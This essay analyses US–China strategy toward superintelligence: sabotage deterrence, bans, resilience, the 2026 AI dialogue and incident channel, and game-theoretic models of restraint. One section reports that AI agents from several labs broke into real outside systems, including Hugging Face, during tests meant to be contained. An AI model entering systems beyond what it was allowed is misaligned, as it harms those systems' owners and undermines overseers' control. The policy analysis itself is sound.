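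The risk of war depends more on what rivals believe than on what is true, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection. He adds that China may not want to attack American AI projects and might prefer to let the Americans succeed first, then copy the results and put them to better use. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt the language-model approach. Rendall and colleagues add that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centers over seemingly harmless work. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They think a preventive attack would be most likely if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

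### Balance, sabotage and not building it

Proposals for restraint depend on one country getting far ahead and then behaving well. The main alternatives are meant to keep any country from getting that far ahead, or to ensure that countries that fall behind can survive.

| Strategy | What both governments must be confident of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | The leader will not use its advantage to trample the other | The promise may not survive the gain in power |
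| Balance through threats of sabotage | Each can stop the other's bid for dominance, and will leave a cautious rival alone | It is hard to know when to strike |
| Not building superintelligence | Nobody is building it in secret | Ordinary commercial work may lead to it |
| Resilience | Neither can cripple the other by surprise | It fails if a sudden, overwhelming lead is possible |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the second strategy, mutual assured AI malfunction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their plan, a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, by anything from cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centers.

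*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) bases its plan on the premise that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Russia, for example, would not trust American assurances. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that governments warn each other which steps would provoke sabotage, above all letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. The threat of sabotage would then give governments a reason to accept inspections.

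Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that words alone would not satisfy Russia, but their plan also needs some trust. China will hold back only if it believes the United States would then leave it alone. If it expects sabotage whatever it does, it has good reason to race and to hide its data centers. A threat deters only when it comes with a believable promise not to carry it out against a rival that complies, and that promise is a form of restraint. It is a much smaller promise than the one Patell and Guest have in mind, though, because the rivals would still be roughly equal in power when the United States had to keep it.

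Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, since a country that loses its AI program to sabotage ends up about where it would have been if it had stopped voluntarily. On this view, a country with a 20 percent chance of avoiding sabotage may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a country down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection and would have reason to choose less alarming methods. They also think that under most forecasts, rivals would have months or years to react once AI starts improving itself.

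Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman would rather nobody built superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race for superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would have good reason to attack before it was ready. Losing control of it would be just as dangerous for the country that made it, and whoever controlled it at home could probably overturn American democracy. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that AI-based military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed, as an example of what would alarm Moscow and Beijing.

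On these assumptions, each country would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only if it expected the other to. This is the stag hunt again, so the countries need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think they could do so because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful now that private companies are pursuing superintelligence by improving the same models they sell to the public. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, which makes arms control unusually hard. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on watermarks or special hardware to make military systems recognizable.

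A ban would need enforcement too. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort against a state that breaks it. This brings back the threat of attack, but a strike that enforces a rule both sides have accepted is less likely to look like aggression.

### Surviving the other side's lead

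In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so there will be no single moment when one country could seize control. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and show restraint in using new abilities. He also wants the United States to stay close to the front in AI and, above all, to make its infrastructure resilient to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to be able to ride out the transition whether or not it wins the race.

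CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses "restraint" in a different sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. It argues that nuclear weapons already keep the United States safe, so China's progress in AI is not an existential threat. Erica Lonergan, one of its two authors, had earlier criticized the "hype" about AI's effects on deterrence in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025). Having fewer American forces near China might reassure Beijing more than a clause in a model's instructions would. But the paper also favors looser rules for AI companies and replacing soldiers with drones, which might reassure Beijing less.

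Mazarr would draw the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks and Khoja if China began to bury and scatter its data centers. In Mazarr's view, such protection removes any hope of a successful first strike, as submarines did in the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a state confirms its "belligerent intentions" when it protects its projects while refusing inspections. Submarines only had to survive long enough to retaliate, whereas a hidden data center could also be where a country is building the system its rivals fear. Both a frightened government and an ambitious one would have reason to bury their data centers, so an outsider could infer very little from the burial alone.

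## The US–China talks on superintelligence in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk regularly about the dangers of advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither promised to limit its AI systems or let the other inspect them, so the agreement is far more modest than the promises of restraint that Patell and Guest proposed.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

At a summit in Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Officials had met once before on the subject, in Geneva in 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side this time because the two governments had made AI part of their trade negotiations. On September 16 he said Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared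 risks" with China, Bessent says*).

Four days later Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York. The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), by the political scientist Erica Lonergan, quotes Bessent as saying he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's commerce ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

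Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House listed the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both lists included a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but they differed on several points.

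| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the leaders agreed about the technology | To call it "super intelligence" | To keep it under human control |
| Place of the talks in wider rules | They must not lead to global governance | The United Nations should be the main channel |

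"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese list, published the same day, uses "AI" throughout. The difference does little harm in itself, but the two governments will have to agree on much harder definitions if they want to report incidents to each other.

The United States and China also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Three days after the visit ended, a Chinese spokesman welcomed further exchanges but said that China wanted the UN to take the leading role (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S*, 2026). A Chinese official could take Kratsios's remark to mean that Washington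 wants warnings from China but no rules for itself, while an American could suspect Beijing of using the UN to slow down the United States, the leader in AI.

In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American nonprofit, that the dialogue should protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings. He said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly. This account comes from a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

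The week of the next summit was less friendly. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about a declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries, objected to "closed and exclusive" groupings, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

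Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than their governments' 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, outsiders have no way to verify the agreement, and an aggressive government would also want humans to make its decisions about war.

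### The November exchange

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming, and so did a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin a week later. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

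More is known about what China wanted to discuss. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person connected with the Chinese negotiators said time had been too short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. They would try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. China also wanted other countries to have a say.

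Lonergan notes that China sees AI partly as a danger to the Party's rule, so Beijing might want to report as an incident something Washington regards as free speech.

### When a test looks like an attack

The strongest argument for a US–China channel is that accidents have already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests meant to be simulations, because a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests.

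If one of those models had entered a Chinese port's computers during a test that went wrong, the intrusion would have looked much like preparation for an attack. Ben Buchanan makes a similar point about human hackers, whose victims can see the access but not its purpose.

Suppose Chinese analysts find the intruder, trace it to an American laboratory, and think there is a 30 percent chance that Washington sent it. The effect of a warning on that estimate depends on how often an honest government would send one and how often an attacker would fake one.

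| Chance of a warning if it was an accident | Chance of a false warning if it was an attack | Estimated chance of an attack after a warning | Estimated chance of an attack if no warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 63% |
| 40% | 20% | 18% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |

In the top row, the channel works well when Washington uses it, but Washington's silence alarms Chinese analysts. That alarm would be unfair if Washington did not know about the accident, because it can pass on only what companies notice and report. In the second row, companies often miss their own break-ins. If the Chinese analysts believe they are in the top row when they are in the second, the channel makes them more suspicious of an innocent silence than they would have been without it. The two governments could reduce this danger by telling each other how much their companies must report at home.

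In the bottom row, a warning is worthless because an attacker would send one just as readily. The sender can fix this by including details an attacker would not want to give away, such as the addresses the intruder used and the passwords it took, so that the victim can shut it out. An attacker who sent these details would lose its access, so a detailed warning is a costly signal, unlike a phone call saying "it was an accident." An honest sender also gives something up, because the details show a rival how the model got in.

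Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes, public statements also do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Some attacks have no government behind them, so no government can warn of them. Bessent has complained that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Chinese companies mostly publish their models' weights, so a criminal in any country can run one on rented computers without Beijing knowing. Unless the two sides agree that the channel doesn't cover such attacks, Washington may count Beijing's silence as evidence against Beijing.

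### Confidence without limits

Lonergan treats the arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other without limiting their arms. She argues that they are not arms control and that it is a mistake to judge them as if they were. They do not slow either country's AI development, change the balance between the two, or provide any means of enforcement or verification.

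By Kydd's standard, such steps are weak evidence of a state's intentions, because an expansionist state would also want to avoid an accidental war and would agree to a hotline as readily as a peaceful state would. The channel resembles the 1960s talks about nuclear locks, which were useful without requiring either side to trust the other's aims.

Openness also benefits some governments more than others. Former American officials quoted by Chow defended the talks as a source of insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument to make to skeptics in Washington, but it appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper, and it would give Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less.

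The best Cold War comparison is the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The American and Soviet navies had spent the 1960s harassing each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The American navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed the agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972, the day before the ABM Treaty. It obliged captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and required notice of dangerous activities at sea, usually three to five days ahead. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and the two navies met every year to review them.

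The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or provide for inspectors, but its record was good. American officers reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards. In October 1973 both fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war and did not clash, although the agreement may not be the reason. The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Most of the agreement's failures came in situations it did not cover. In 1984 an American carrier hit a submerged Soviet submarine, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet waters in the Black Sea.

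| | Incidents at Sea | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The two navies | Not announced; economic officials negotiated it |
| Conduct it rules out | Mock attacks and dangerous maneuvers | None |
| Who notices an incident | Both crews, at once | Perhaps only the victim or only the developer |
| Review | Every year | A dialogue with no published schedule |

The most important difference is that the navies had a list of things captains must not do, which made a breach easy to recognize, while the AI channel has no such list. An equivalent rule might require developers to test hacking abilities only on computers with no connection to the internet. Neither government gains anything from an accidental break-in, so both could accept the rule without trusting the other. Abiri, the law professor who criticized the race to deregulate, suggested in Caixin in November that the talks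 should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

The AI talks' origin in trade negotiations is also a weakness. Sailors ran the naval agreement and mostly kept it out of politics. The trade truce between the United States and China runs only until January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could end too, just when a misread incident would do the most damage.

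China's record with hotlines is another reason for caution. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. The two militaries now plan a memorandum on crisis communication, which appears on the Chinese list of results. The memorandum might do more for AI incidents than the new channel, if calls go to the people who would have to decide whether an intrusion is an attack.

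### Calls to slow down

The proposal for a channel came a week after Dario Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown. People in both capitals disagreed about whether his call and Anthropic's offer of a conditional pause came from real alarm, commercial interest or a strategy for keeping China behind.

Amodei's own words support the strategic reading, which Chinese state media preferred, since he wanted to keep the chip restrictions and the American lead. But if keeping the lead were his only aim, the restrictions would have been enough. He also asked American laboratories to slow down, which would reduce that lead, at a time when the government was letting them proceed freely.

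The commercial reading is harder to dismiss, because a slowdown that bound everyone would suit a company near the front. It would save the company money on computing and make it harder for others to overtake it. David Sacks's suggestion that worried companies slow down on their own would be a fair test of sincerity, because a company that did so would put itself at a disadvantage. The test is harsh, though, because a sincere company might still refuse if it believed that slowing down alone would change nothing.

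If American laboratories verifiably slowed down, China would face less danger whether they did it out of fear or for profit, so Beijing doesn't need to settle Amodei's motives. Eyre Crowe applied similar reasoning to a threat in 1907, when he thought Britain could decide how to respond to the German fleet without knowing what it was for. Beijing does need to know whether the American government would allow a slowdown, and Trump rejected the idea within a day. Three days later, Bessent was talking about shared risks, so the administration had acknowledged some of the danger without accepting a slowdown.

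### Is restraint rational?

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether that holds depends largely on how dangerous racing to build it is.

Suppose a country that races alone gains 20 from its lead and the other loses 20. If both race, neither gains a lead. Each country that races also runs a separate risk of causing a disaster in which both countries lose 100.

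| Risk from each country that races | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 15 | −25 | −10 |
| 40% | 0 | −20 | −60 | −64 |

At a risk of 40 percent, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so neither government needs to trust the other. At 5 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does, although each government would prefer that both held back. In this prisoner's dilemma, restraint works only if each can quickly see that the other has started racing and respond. It fails if the first to cheat could gain a decisive advantage before the other caught up, because the response would come too late.

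The governments' beliefs about the risk therefore matter as much as the risk itself. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests he is thinking of the top row. If Chinese leaders privately feared something closer to the bottom row, it would be in their interest to hold back even while Americans raced. But they would have no reason to say so, because Washington could then race without worrying about them. A dialogue on risks is a good place to learn what the other side believes, although each government has a reason to hide its beliefs.

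### The case against reassuring China

Skeptics doubt that China would keep a bargain. In the deterrence model's terms, they see it as an expansionist state that would use American restraint to catch up. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, as Lonergan notes, and it has not given up the option of taking Taiwan by force. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

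The plan is weak evidence, since American officials talk about AI in much the same way. An earlier promise is better evidence. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell, though the fall had begun before the agreement. By 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was well outside its terms. The agreement had no means of verification, and nothing the two governments announced in 2026 has one either.

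This is a strong argument against an American slowdown that relies on China's word and against loosening chip restrictions as a gesture, but it has little bearing on the incident channel. The United States maintained the naval agreement even in years when it believed the Soviet Union was expanding, because a collision would have been just as dangerous with an aggressive rival as with a frightened one. An aggressive China could use the channel to send a false warning as cover for a real attack, but American analysts could guard against that by disregarding any warning without technical details.
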